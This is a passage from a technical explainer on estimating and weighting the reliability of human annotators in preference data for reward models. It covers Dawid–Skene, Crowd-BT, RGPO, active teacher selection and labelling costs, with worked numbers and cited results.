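An expert who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and a novice who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. If two novices disagree with the expert, the expert's label wins by 2.94 to 1.69 and is right in 78% of such cases. It would take four novices to outvote the expert. A teacher who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote counts for the output they rejected. For a teacher who follows the Boltzmann formula, the weight w is β times the reward gap.

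Suppose the same expert is right only 60% of the time on a second subject, while the novices are still right 70% of the time. The expert's weight there is 0.41, so the novices outvote the expert, and they are right in 78% of the disagreements.

A learner that gives each teacher a single score ignores differences between subjects, so it favors the wrong teachers in one of these two. If the expert labels both subjects equally often, their average accuracy is 77.5% and their weight is 1.24. The novices' combined weight of 1.69 then exceeds the expert's in both subjects, even the expert's strong one. If nine-tenths of the expert's labels come from the strong subject, the average rises to 91.5% and the weight to 2.38, so the expert outweighs the novices in both subjects, even the one the expert barely knows.

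### Scoring teachers without an answer key

The weights require each teacher's accuracy, and most comparisons have no known answer to measure it against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved a similar problem for errors in patient records, where the true response was unavailable. Applied to preference labels, their method has four steps:

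1. Guess the better output in every pair, usually by majority vote.
2. Score each teacher by how often they chose the guessed output.
3. Use the scores as weights to calculate how likely each output is to be the better one.
4. Score the teachers again using these probabilities, and repeat until the scores stop changing.

In an earlier example, three teachers each labelled every pair. Expert A was right 95% of the time, and novices B and C were each right 76% of the time. The table shows what the method would estimate from their labels alone, given a very large number of pairs.

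| Round | A's estimated accuracy | B's and C's | Estimated chance that A is right when B and C both disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 91.6% | 81.8% | 35% |
| 1 | 91.3% | 78.6% | 44% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 48% |
| 3 | 92.2% | 77.4% | 50% |
| Final | 95.0% | 76.0% | 65% |

The majority vote overestimates B's and C's accuracy, because any mistake they share counts as correct. But A agrees with each of them more often than they agree with each other, so A's weight gradually rises until A can outvote them both. The share of correct labels rises from 92% to 95%. Dawid and Skene call their algorithm "slow but sure", and in this example it takes many more rounds to get from 92.2% to 95%.

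The full method gives each teacher an error matrix instead of a single accuracy. Each row corresponds to a true answer, such as "A is better", "B is better" or "tie", and lists how often the teacher gives each label when that answer is true. The matrix can therefore describe a teacher who calls too many pairs a tie.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, point out that the standard algorithm often estimates some of these probabilities as exactly 0 or 1, which is rarely plausible. A teacher who agreed with the guessed answer on all three pairs they labelled would get an accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. Their software avoids this by starting with a weak belief about each teacher, equivalent to about eight imaginary labels, 60% of them correct. If the true answers were known, a teacher with three correct labels out of three would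 then have an estimated accuracy of 71% and a weight of 0.89, while one with 95 correct out of 100 would have 92% and 2.50.

### Fitting rewards and reliabilities together

Dawid and Skene's method treats each pair as a separate question. It cannot use the fact that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is probably better than C. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, therefore combined it with the Bradley–Terry model. The result is Crowd-BT, described earlier, with a separate probability η of following the true rewards for each teacher k:

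$$P_k(A \succ B) = \eta_k\,\sigma(r(A) - r(B)) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(r(B) - r(A))$$

Here σ is the logistic function. The learner first sets η to 1 for every teacher and fits the rewards. It then holds the rewards fixed and finds the η that best explains each teacher's labels. It refits the rewards with these values and repeats both steps. Labels from a teacher with η = 0.5 stop affecting the rewards, while labels from a teacher with η near 0 are treated as evidence for the opposite preference.

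Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 12,728 comparisons in which 624 people judged which of two texts was harder to read. They checked the resulting rankings against expert reading levels for the 491 texts. With the same setting for each method, Crowd-BT ranked 69.8% of pairs of texts correctly, and the plain Bradley–Terry model 68.2%. A model with a separate noise level for each person, which resembles a β per teacher, reached 68.6%. Replacing the individual labels with majority votes gave the worst result, 66.9%. The gains are small, perhaps because most of these people were good at the task. In a simulation with 100 teachers who were right two-thirds of the time on average but varied widely, Crowd-BT raised accuracy from 80.0% to 86.9%.

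Another simulation compared ways of distributing 4,000 labels among pairs of 100 objects. Crowd-BT ranked about 95% of pairs correctly when each of 4,000 sampled pairs had one label, 89% when 400 pairs had ten labels each, and 80% when 200 pairs had twenty. It could estimate teachers' reliability with only one label per pair because each object appeared in about 80 different comparisons.

But most answers from a language model appear in only one comparison, so the learner needs several labels for that comparison or a way to infer the answer's quality from similar answers. A reward model can make this inference because it scores answers by their content. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* similarly combines the annotators' judgements with attributes of the objects they compare. However, a large reward model can also learn a teacher's mistakes,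 which makes that teacher look reliable.

Variants of Crowd-BT remain in use. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses Crowd-BT as a baseline, along with newer methods that estimate each annotator's precision. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) combines a Bradley–Terry model of rater quality with prior beliefs and is quick to compute.

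### A β for every voter

*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to Chatbot Arena. It gave each voter an ability that multiplies the gap between two models' scores, equivalent to a β per teacher, and estimated the abilities and scores together. The dataset had 33,000 conversations from about 13,000 internet addresses, but the study kept only those from voters with at least 50 votes, because estimates from fewer votes are unstable. This left 42 voters and 4,321 votes.

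Adding voters' abilities improved predictions of their votes slightly, from 0.750 to 0.758 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with a margin of about 0.007 on each figure. The method helped much more when Liu, Li and colleagues deliberately altered some voters' choices, for example by reversing them all. In those tests, am-ELO made only about 30% as many changes to the original ranking as the usual method did, and it identified the altered voters with up to 95% accuracy. However, a voter who reverses every choice is much easier to find than one who is wrong about a single subject.

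Labels alone cannot rule out a complete reversal of scores and abilities, so the researchers assume that most teachers are right by requiring the abilities to add up to a positive number. Without that rule, five runs of their test from random starting points produced the same ranking twice and its exact reverse three times.

In am-ELO, an annotator's ability score measures how well their votes agree with the overall ranking of the models, not how well they judge a particular answer. Suppose a generally weaker model gives better answers about drug doses. A nurse who votes for it on those questions will get a lower ability score than someone who votes for the stronger model every time. Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot describe all of an annotator's abilities.

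### Separate scores for separate subjects

One remedy is to give each teacher a separate accuracy for each subject and run the same four steps within each subject. For the nurse and the programmer, the learner would estimate four accuracies instead of two. In their survey, Liu, Shi and Sun describe models that let β vary between types of context, and others that predict β from a person's background.

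They also describe reward models that take information about the annotator as an input:

$$r(v,x,y) = v^{\top}\Theta\,\phi(x,y)$$

Here v describes the annotator, φ(x, y) describes an answer y to a prompt x, and Θ is a matrix that the learner fits to everyone's labels. The researchers keep Θ low-rank, so a few shared patterns account for the differences between people. Such a model could learn that nurses' choices depend strongly on whether a dose is correct and that programmers' choices hardly do. But it represents this as a difference in what the two groups want, so it would represent a misconception as a preference. Developers would still have to decide whose reward to use for questions about drugs. The survey doesn't compare how well these models perform.

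Estimating an annotator's accuracy separately for each subject takes far more labels than estimating it overall. MultiPref has about 184 labels per annotator. For someone who is right 75% of the time, checking that many labels against known answers would estimate their accuracy with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. If the labels were split equally among ten subjects, each subject would have about 18, and the standard error would be 10 points. Reducing it to 3.2 points in every subject would take ten times as many labels.

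Without known answers, the learner has to compare a teacher's labels with other teachers' labels on the same pairs, and how useful the comparison is depends on how accurate those other teachers are. The table shows how many pairs the learner would need to estimate the same teacher's accuracy from their agreement with one colleague. It assumes independent errors and, generously, that the learner already knows the colleague's accuracy.

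| Colleague's accuracy | Pairs needed, compared with checking against known answers |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.3 times as many |
| 75% | 5 times as many |
| 60% | 33 times as many |

Expertise is hardest to measure in specialist subjects, because most of the other teachers available for comparison are close to guessing. Having every teacher label some pairs that a known specialist also labels would help more than the same amount of overlap between novices.

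Partial pooling makes better use of scarce labels. Pullin and colleagues describe a version in which each rater's error rates start near the average of all raters and move away only as evidence accumulates. A developer could do the same across subjects, starting the nurse's score for drug doses at her overall average. If that average is 75% and counts as eight labels, twelve correct drug labels out of twelve would raise her score to 90%, while two out of two would raise it to 80%. Her score on a subject with few labels therefore stays close to her overall average, which separate scores were meant to replace.

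### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Huang and colleagues applied Dawid and Skene's method to language model training in Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). RGPO estimates a three-by-three error matrix for each annotator, with a row and a column for each possible label (first answer preferred, second answer preferred, or tie). It uses these matrices to infer the most probable true label for each pair, then discards the pairs whose inferred label is a tie.

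RGPO then gives each remaining pair a weight. It averages the diagonal of each annotator's matrix to get a single reliability score, and uses those scores to calculate what share of the vote each answer received. The weight depends on how one-sided the vote was:

$$s = 1 - H, \qquad \tilde{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

H is the entropy of the weighted vote, which is 0 if everyone agreed and 1 if the vote was evenly split. With the default λ of 1, an evenly split pair has a weight of 0.50 and a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88. If the annotators are equally reliable, a 3-to-2 vote has a weight of 0.51 and a 4-to-1 vote has a weight of 0.64. The method multiplies each pair's training loss by its weight.

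The researchers added RGPO to three methods that train a language model directly on comparisons: DPO, SimPO and IPO. They used two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and measured how often the trained models beat an older GPT-4 model on the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The baselines counted every annotator's vote equally. These are the results for MultiPref, with AlpacaEval figures adjusted for answer length.

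| Method | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3% | 36.9% | 49.1% | 74.4% |
| DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% | 50.8% | 78.2% |
| DPO with RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% | 52.0% | 77.1% |
| SimPO | 60.5% | 36.1% | 73.1% | 82.8% |
| SimPO with RGPO | 63.3% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| IPO | 42.0% | 51.9% | 54.6% | 81.3% |
| IPO with RGPO | 42.9% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 80.9% |

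If the unadjusted AlpacaEval scores are also counted, RGPO improved 16 of 18 results on MultiPref, with a median gain of 1.2 percentage points. Huang and colleagues report that seven of the 16 gains were statistically significant.

It is less clear that these gains came from estimating who was reliable. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% for the equal vote, so it trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. This also explains why training took 19% less time, which the paper presents as a separate advantage. Dropping close pairs might help even without estimating each annotator's reliability. When the researchers dropped labels that annotators had marked as unsure, it helped less than RGPO, but this removed only 4% of the labels. A better control would use the equal vote to drop as many pairs as RGPO did, or shuffle the annotators' identities before estimating their reliability.

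Most of the benefit came from the new labels. For Llama trained with DPO, the new labels alone raised the Arena-Hard score from 43.7% to 45.4%, and adding the weights raised it to 46.6%. Using the weights alone lowered the score from 43.7% to 42.5%.

HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each label, so it provides an accidental version of the shuffling test. Huang and colleagues treated all the first-listed labels as one annotator's, all the second-listed labels as another's, and so on up to six. RGPO again improved 16 of 18 results. The largest gains were with SimPO, which had performed far worse than no preference training. There, RGPO raised Llama's Arena-Hard score from 6.1% to 26.1%, still below the 36.9% it scored without preference training. With DPO and IPO, the gains were at most 3 points.

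The estimated reliability of the six positions ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, and the researchers take this as evidence that the positions reflect real differences in how people label. The range could also come from differences between the pairs, for example if the later positions are filled mostly when a pair is disputed. If RGPO works about as well with made-up annotators as with real ones, its benefit may come mainly from removing ambiguous pairs.

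RGPO also gives each annotator one score for all subjects. The matrix distinguishes errors by which answer is better, not by the answers' subject. The paper says its scores take difficulty into account, but the model has no term for difficulty, so a specialist who gets the hardest questions may look less reliable than a novice who gets easy ones. The paper also doesn't check whether MultiPref's experts scored higher than its crowd workers, which would have been a useful test. The lowest scores belonged mostly to people with very few labels.

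Finally, RGPO assumes that every pair has one true preference. In one example, four people split evenly over two lists of ways to keep food warm, and RGPO picked one list as the winner but gave the pair little weight. If such a split reflects differences in taste, Ghafouri and colleagues would keep both views. They recommend discounting a label only when it doesn't reflect a real preference.

### Allowing for errors without knowing who made them

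Many datasets have one label per pair and no record of who gave it. Developers can still use a noise-robust loss, which assumes an overall error rate and limits the influence of labels that look wrong. The loss by Wang and colleagues described earlier is of this kind. Another comes from giving everyone the same η in Crowd-BT. If the assumed error rate is ε, a label that prefers A to B adds

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

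where Δ is the learned reward of A minus that of B.

Suppose the reward model scores B three points above A, but a teacher prefers A. The table shows how strongly the teacher's label pushes the two scores towards that preference, measured by the slope of the loss.

| Loss | Expert (η = 0.95) | Novice (η = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Robust loss, ε = 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Crowd-BT with each teacher's own η | 0.44 | 0.06 |

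The robust loss discounts the expert's correction as heavily as the novice's mistake, whereas Crowd-BT gives the expert almost eight times as much influence. If all teachers are equally skilled, treating their labels alike has no downside. The robust loss is also safer when there are too few labels to estimate individual reliability, because it needs only one number for the whole dataset. But when a reward model has learned a common misconception, the robust loss discounts the few labels that could correct it.

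### Agreement on the wrong answer

All methods that estimate reliability from labels alone rate teachers as more reliable when they agree with others, and assume that teachers who agree have each detected the truth independently. Suppose instead that the nurse's nine colleagues all respond to the same cue, how confident an answer sounds, and that the confident answer has the right dose in half the pairs. As before, the nurse picks the right dose 95% of the time, and each colleague picks the confident answer 70% of the time.

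The method of Dawid and Skene would then treat the more confident-sounding answer as the true one. It would rate each colleague as 70% accurate. The nurse chooses the confident answer half the time, so the method would rate her as a guesser and give her labels zero weight. The weighted labels would be right 50% of the time, whereas the nurse's labels alone would be right 95% of the time. Scoring each subject separately would not help, because the nurse looks like a guesser in the subject she knows best.

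If most teachers are usually wrong, the estimated ranking can come out backwards. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, teachers were right a third of the time on average, and Crowd-BT ranked only 10.9% of pairs correctly. When the learner instead started from each teacher's accuracy on five pairs with known answers, it could identify the teachers who were usually wrong and reverse their labels, and it ranked 89.7% of pairs correctly.

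In the nurse's case, the developers' choice of questions matters. If the right dose is always in the confident answer, the nurse will score 95% and her colleagues 70%, so the colleagues will seem useful. If half of the confident answers are wrong, the colleagues will score about 50%, which shows that they are following something other than the dose. The learner also has to keep using the known answers throughout training, because the confident-answer explanation fits the remaining labels better than the true one.

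Developers without known answers could use the nurse's labels as the answer key. This slightly distorts her colleagues' scores, since she is wrong 5% of the time. A colleague who is always right would score 95%, and one who is right 70% of the time, with independent errors, would score 68%. But the developers would need some evidence from outside the labels, such as her qualifications, to know that they should trust the nurse.

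## Which teacher should be asked which question?

One rule is to send each comparison to the teacher with the highest β for it. In simulations by Daniels-Koch and Freedman, this more than tripled the walking robot's score. The rule can fail because a teacher who never errs shows the learner which output is better but not by how much. A reward model also needs the size of the gap, for example to weigh correctness against style.

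*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, by Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, argues that a less reliable teacher's mistakes can show how much better one output is than another. Suppose output A is slightly better than output B. A perfect judge always picks A, just as they would if A were far better. A less reliable teacher sometimes picks B, and the more often they do, the smaller the gap must be.

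### How much one label reveals

Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. For a reward gap Δ, one label provides

$$I = \beta^2\,p\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

where p is the teacher's chance of picking the better output. If β is very low, the teacher's choices hardly depend on the gap. If β is very high, the teacher makes almost no mistakes from which to estimate it. The table shows both effects for a gap of 1. The last column gives the approximate number of labels needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.1.

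| β | Chance of being right | Information per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.010 | 10,100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 230 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 350 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 0.005 | 22,000 |

For any gap, a teacher's answer provides the most information when β is about 2.4 divided by the gap, which makes the teacher right 92% of the time. The most expert teacher can therefore be the wrong choice only on comparisons they get right more than 92% of the time. By the earlier estimate, ordinary teachers in the 2020 summarization study were right about 83% of the time, so on hard comparisons a more expert teacher will usually also provide more information.

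### Barnett and colleagues' selection rule

The learner in this work starts with a probability distribution P(w) over the possible weights w of the reward function. It draws a random pair of items and chooses the teacher whose answer should leave it with the smallest error:

$$\beta^* = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{w}\,\mathbb{E}_{I \mid w,\beta}\big[\, M\big(P(w \mid I, \beta),\, w\big) \,\big]$$

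Here, I is the teacher's answer, and M measures how far the updated belief is from the true weights. The true weights and the answer are unknown, so the learner averages over both. It then asks the chosen teacher, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and draws another pair.

The best teacher to ask depends on what the learner is unsure about. In one case, the gap is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the learner doesn't know which output is better. In another, the learner knows that A is better, but the gap is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. The table shows how much one label reduces the expected squared error in each case.

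| What the learner doesn't know | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which output is better | 21% | 58% | over 99% |
| How much better it is | 9% | 13% | 0.3% |

A sensible learner therefore asks experts first and less reliable teachers later. Barnett and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated restaurant recommender, where the β of the most informative teacher fell as learning went on. The simulation had 21 teachers, with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. The learner asked 100 questions in each of 100 runs. The selection rule gave lower errors than always asking the teacher with β = 4, always asking one with β = 1, or choosing at random.

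The "less rational" teachers in this experiment were still good judges. Given the ranges of weights and features, the rewards of two restaurants typically differ by about 30, and at that gap even a teacher with β = 0.2 picks the better restaurant 99.8% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence for asking novices.

### Why the learner has to know β

Barnett and colleagues gave their learner every teacher's β in advance. Without it, the learner couldn't distinguish a noisy teacher from a small gap in reward between the answers, because the labels depend only on the product of β and the gap. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* finds the same ambiguity across whole datasets. In its model, the expected share of correct labels can rise from 73% to 84% either because the annotators are better or because the answers differ more in quality.

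The teacher's mistakes must also become rarer as the gap in quality between the two answers grows. Slips such as pressing the wrong key don't become rarer, so they can't be used to estimate the size of the gap. A teacher who follows confident wording makes mistakes when the worse answer sounds more confident, which can happen whether the gap is small or large.

Deliberately asking a less reliable teacher is therefore riskier than asking an expert. The reason for asking such a teacher is to estimate the size of the reward gaps between outputs, and a wrong β rescales every gap that the learner estimates from that teacher's labels. An expert's choice between two outputs is probably right even if the developer uses the wrong β for the expert.

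Developers can estimate reliability by including golden questions, whose answers they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) shortlists comparisons for which a reward model's confidence is very high, and human experts can then check them. In a test with 90 annotators, these questions identified good annotators better than the usual survey method of telling people which answer to select. But, like HREF's test on easy pairs, they may identify only careless annotators.

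### Deciding when to ask

The selection rule looks only one question ahead and treats all questions as free. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues add question costs and long-term planning in *Active teacher selection for reward learning*. They call their problem the Hidden Utility Bandit, after the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts.

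In their version, each machine, or "arm", produces items with fixed probabilities. At each step, the learner either pulls an arm or pays a teacher to compare two randomly chosen items. When it pulls an arm, it sees the item and receives the item's utility (the paper's word for reward) but doesn't learn what that utility is. It aims to collect as much utility as possible after subtracting its payments to teachers, with later steps counting for less. All teachers share one utility function, and each teacher's β is the same for every comparison.

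The main test is a system that recommends conferences to a doctoral student. In the paper's example, application papers have a relevance of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference publishes 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, for an average relevance of 6.6. Another publishes 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers had a relevance of only 6, the three types would keep the same order, but the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, making the second conference better. The learner therefore has to learn how far apart the types are in relevance as well as their order.

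Freedman and colleagues solve the problem with Active Teacher Selection (ATS). ATS keeps a belief about the utilities and about what each arm produces. Before each step, a planner called POMCPOW draws possible worlds from this belief and simulates sequences of arm pulls and questions in them. At the end of each simulated sequence, the planner estimates the remaining value by assuming the learner keeps pulling the arm that looks best. ATS then takes the first step of the most promising plan. It can therefore ask a question even when its benefit comes much later.

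The researchers ran each method 25 times on each of 20 versions of the task, with 1,000 steps per run. The baselines explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps, estimated the utilities once, and then always recommended the conference that looked best. ATS earned the most on average and estimated the utilities most accurately. The baselines with 100 and 200 steps of exploration recommended the best conference about as often as ATS, but earned less because they explored for longer. When ATS chose when to ask but a random professor answered, it typically failed to identify the best conference.

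These results probably show the value of avoiding guessers more than the value of informative mistakes. The three professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. When two types of paper differ by 3, the professor with β = 0.01 picks the better one only 50.7% of the time, and the learner would need about 40,000 of that professor's answers to estimate the gap with a standard error of 1. The professor with β = 50 almost never errs. A professor chosen at random is therefore guessing, or nearly guessing, two times out of three. The baselines were also at a disadvantage because they estimated utilities only from the answers of the professor with β = 0.01.

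ATS needs to know each β, but the researchers show how to estimate it. If a teacher picks the worse of two items with probability P, then

$$\beta \times \text{gap} = \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right)$$

A teacher who errs on 27% of answers about a pair scores 1.0 and one who errs on 5% scores 2.9, so the second teacher's β is about three times the first's. In 100 simulations with two teachers whose β values were 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, which Freedman and colleagues consider accurate. The root mean squared error is therefore about 0.25, which is small enough to distinguish a good judge from a near-guesser but too large to measure a β of 0.01. The method also requires many answers about the same pair, and a real teacher would remember their earlier answers.

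When the professors' fees were higher, ATS asked fewer questions and took longer to find the best conference. In a simulated vaccine trial, the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests, ranging from a $1.20 symptom survey to a $62 laboratory test. ATS identified the best vaccine with few tests. A method that vaccinated at every step and never tested earned slightly more but did not learn which vaccine was best.

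These problems are all tiny, with three kinds of item, three arms and three teachers. ATS tracks probabilities over a grid of possible utilities, which is impossible for a neural network with billions of parameters. Freedman and colleagues suggested approximations for that case but did not test them.

### Choosing the teacher and the comparison together

A single β per teacher would make the nurse and the programmer from earlier sections interchangeable. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead gives each teacher a separate β for each topic and selects the comparison and the teacher at the same time. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of features of the answer. If z is the difference between two answers' features, one label adds

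$$\beta^2\,p\,(1-p)\,z z^{\top}$$

to a matrix that records what the learner knows about the weights. At each step, the algorithm picks the teacher and comparison that most increase the matrix's determinant, which shrinks the range of plausible weights. If the learner already knows the weight of style but not of correctness, it will tend to choose answers that differ in correctness and a teacher who can judge it.

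The paper proves that the teacher with the highest β is not always the most informative, but its conclusion that developers should not rely only on lawyers for questions about law is too strong as general advice. At a gap of 1, the nurse's label on a drug dose (β = 3) provides 41 times as much information as the programmer's (β = 0.2). The programmer's label becomes more informative only when the gap is so large that the nurse is almost certain to be right, as at a gap of 4. Even then, a learner could give the nurse a closer comparison instead. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) recommends choosing varied answers and pairs whose rewards differ moderately, for much the same reason.

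In a simulation with 20 teachers, five topics and 1,000 labels, choosing both the teacher and the comparison at random gave an average error of 3.30 in the weights. The error fell to 2.16 when the algorithm chose only the teacher, 1.48 when it chose only the comparison, and 1.25 when it chose both. Even the lowest error is large, since setting all five weights to zero would have done no worse. The algorithm was given the true β values in this simulation. In another, it selected well when the β values it used were too high, but the researchers did not test values that were too low.

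The researchers also used PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of language models. They divided the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and estimated a β for each pairing of group and topic. They then trained reward models on 5,000 selected comparisons and had each model pick the best of two to four answers. The table shows the average human rating of the picked answers, out of 100.

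| What the algorithm selects | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Comparison only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Teacher only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Both | 69.7 | 69.8 |

Selecting both the teacher and the question was best in each case, but the gain over random selection was at most one point. Selecting only the teacher helped with one batch size and not with the other. No new teachers answered questions for this experiment, so it does not show how well the method would work with people. To fix the scale of β, the researchers set it to 1 for every group on one topic, which assumes that all 14 groups are equally reliable on that topic. Because the model has one reward for everyone, a group with unusual tastes would get a low β, and the algorithm would tend to consult it less.

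The method is most rigorous when developers train only the last layer of a reward model. It needs approximations for deep networks, and Liu and colleagues note in their survey that nobody has fully studied how good these are. Much research on active learning still assumes one teacher. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) leaves multiple annotators to future work and warns that crowd-sourced labels may mix several kinds of preference that its algorithms cannot easily capture.

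### Sending questions to specialist pools

Developers can avoid estimating β by forming pools of teachers with the right qualifications, as Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer3-Preference. Besides knowledge, such pools can differ in where their members live. People in India made up 19.9% of the programming pool but 2.8% of the general one. Sending questions to specialists therefore also changes whose tastes shape the reward in each subject. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimated β values could similarly lead a learner to neglect some groups of people.

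Screening is cruder because it determines who joins the pool but not who answers which question. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI's 2022 project tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. A specialist who knew more than the researchers could have scored lower as a result.

Many methods for ordinary classification first pick the most useful question and then the annotator likely to answer it best, according to *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025). The paper's own method also accounts for annotators' mood and fatigue, so the best person for a question could change during the day.

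The largest recent trial with real people, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), divided work between humans and an AI system. In the trial, 475 people checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI system searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with its most common verdict. The researchers used the human majority verdict wherever this confidence was 62% or lower.

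| Who judges | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| People for the 280, AI for the rest | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The people were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences that were hard for the AI, so always asking the AI would have been a mistake. The 89.3% accuracy is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people also saw the evidence the AI had found. Showing them its verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. The task was to check facts, so the trial does not show whether the same division of work would improve preference labels or a reward model trained on them.

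### Letting teachers skip questions

Teachers can also do some of the selection themselves by skipping questions outside their knowledge, which Google reportedly stopped some Gemini raters from doing. Skipping loses little information if the right specialist also answers. At a gap of 1, for example, the programmer's label on a drug dose adds only 2% to the information from the nurse's. Skipping helps most when the learner assumes the same β for everyone, because that learner would otherwise give the programmer's label as much influence as the nurse's.

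Letting teachers skip questions works only if they recognize what they don't know. Someone with a settled misconception has no reason to skip. Scoring rules also affect this choice. In the study by Jain and colleagues, raters could skip or answer "Can't confidently assess", but the researchers asked them to avoid both and counted "Can't confidently assess" as wrong. A developer who wants honest skips should not penalize them. The developer should also send skipped comparisons to someone else, because dropping them would leave the reward model with few labels on the hardest subjects.

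### Training teachers

Developers can train the teachers they have instead of finding better ones. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn to judge the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle making deliveries on a grid. The vehicle lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination.

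A person could judge a clip by the points the vehicle collects or by how good its decisions are. The vehicle may collect more points in a clip where it picks up a coin than in one where it heads straight for the destination but does not arrive before the clip ends. The researchers taught one group to compare points and another to compare decisions, and taught a control group neither rule. Each group had ten people, and each person judged 50 pairs of clips.

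Both kinds of training made people's choices fit the taught rule better. Training people to judge decisions also led to better learned reward functions, but training them to count points led to comparatively poor ones. When the researchers taught the rules in one game and collected preferences in another, only the points rule carried over. They suspect that the decision rule was too tiring to apply in an unfamiliar game.

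All the participants had already learned the true reward function, so the training changed how they applied their knowledge rather than adding to it. Such training could help a nurse and a programmer agree on whether "better" means safer or more complete, but it would not teach the programmer about drug doses. Some older systems try to pass on knowledge directly. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* describes one from 2012 in which the best annotator for a question teaches the weakest.

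### What expertise costs

The best teacher also depends on price, which varies widely. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a collection of reward models, trained annotators cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per preference pair. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected 1,530 pairwise judgements and 1,539 rubric scores from 51 lawyers. Valued at $125 to $1,000 an hour, their time was worth about $48,500, or nearly $16 per judgement or score.

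Cheap annotation can end up costing more if much of the work is unusable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Their work cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but $93.33 after the researchers discarded unreliable workers. Carefully recruited students cost $68.75 per 100.

AI annotators are sometimes even cheaper. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates at most $0.0025 per example for a model that researchers run themselves and about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, compared with £0.41 for labels from three crowd workers. *CrowdAgent* (2025) gives most examples to machines and reserves human experts for ambiguous ones.

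Dividing information by price gives a rough guide to which teacher to ask. The table assumes a gap of 1 and uses the lawyers' cost as the specialist's price and the top Skywork price for everyone else. These prices come from different tasks, so only large differences in the table mean much.

| Teacher | β | Price per label | Information per label | Information per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 3 | $15.80 | 0.41 | 0.026 |
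| Competent generalist | 1 | $0.70 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Near-guesser | 0.2 | $0.70 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

Where generalists judge reasonably well, paying for a specialist makes little sense, because a generalist provides about 11 times as much information per dollar. Where generalists are nearly guessing, the specialist is better value even at more than 20 times the price. This assumes that teachers err independently. If the generalists all prefer the more confident answer, collecting more of their labels will only repeat the same mistake, and the developer will need the specialist at almost any price.
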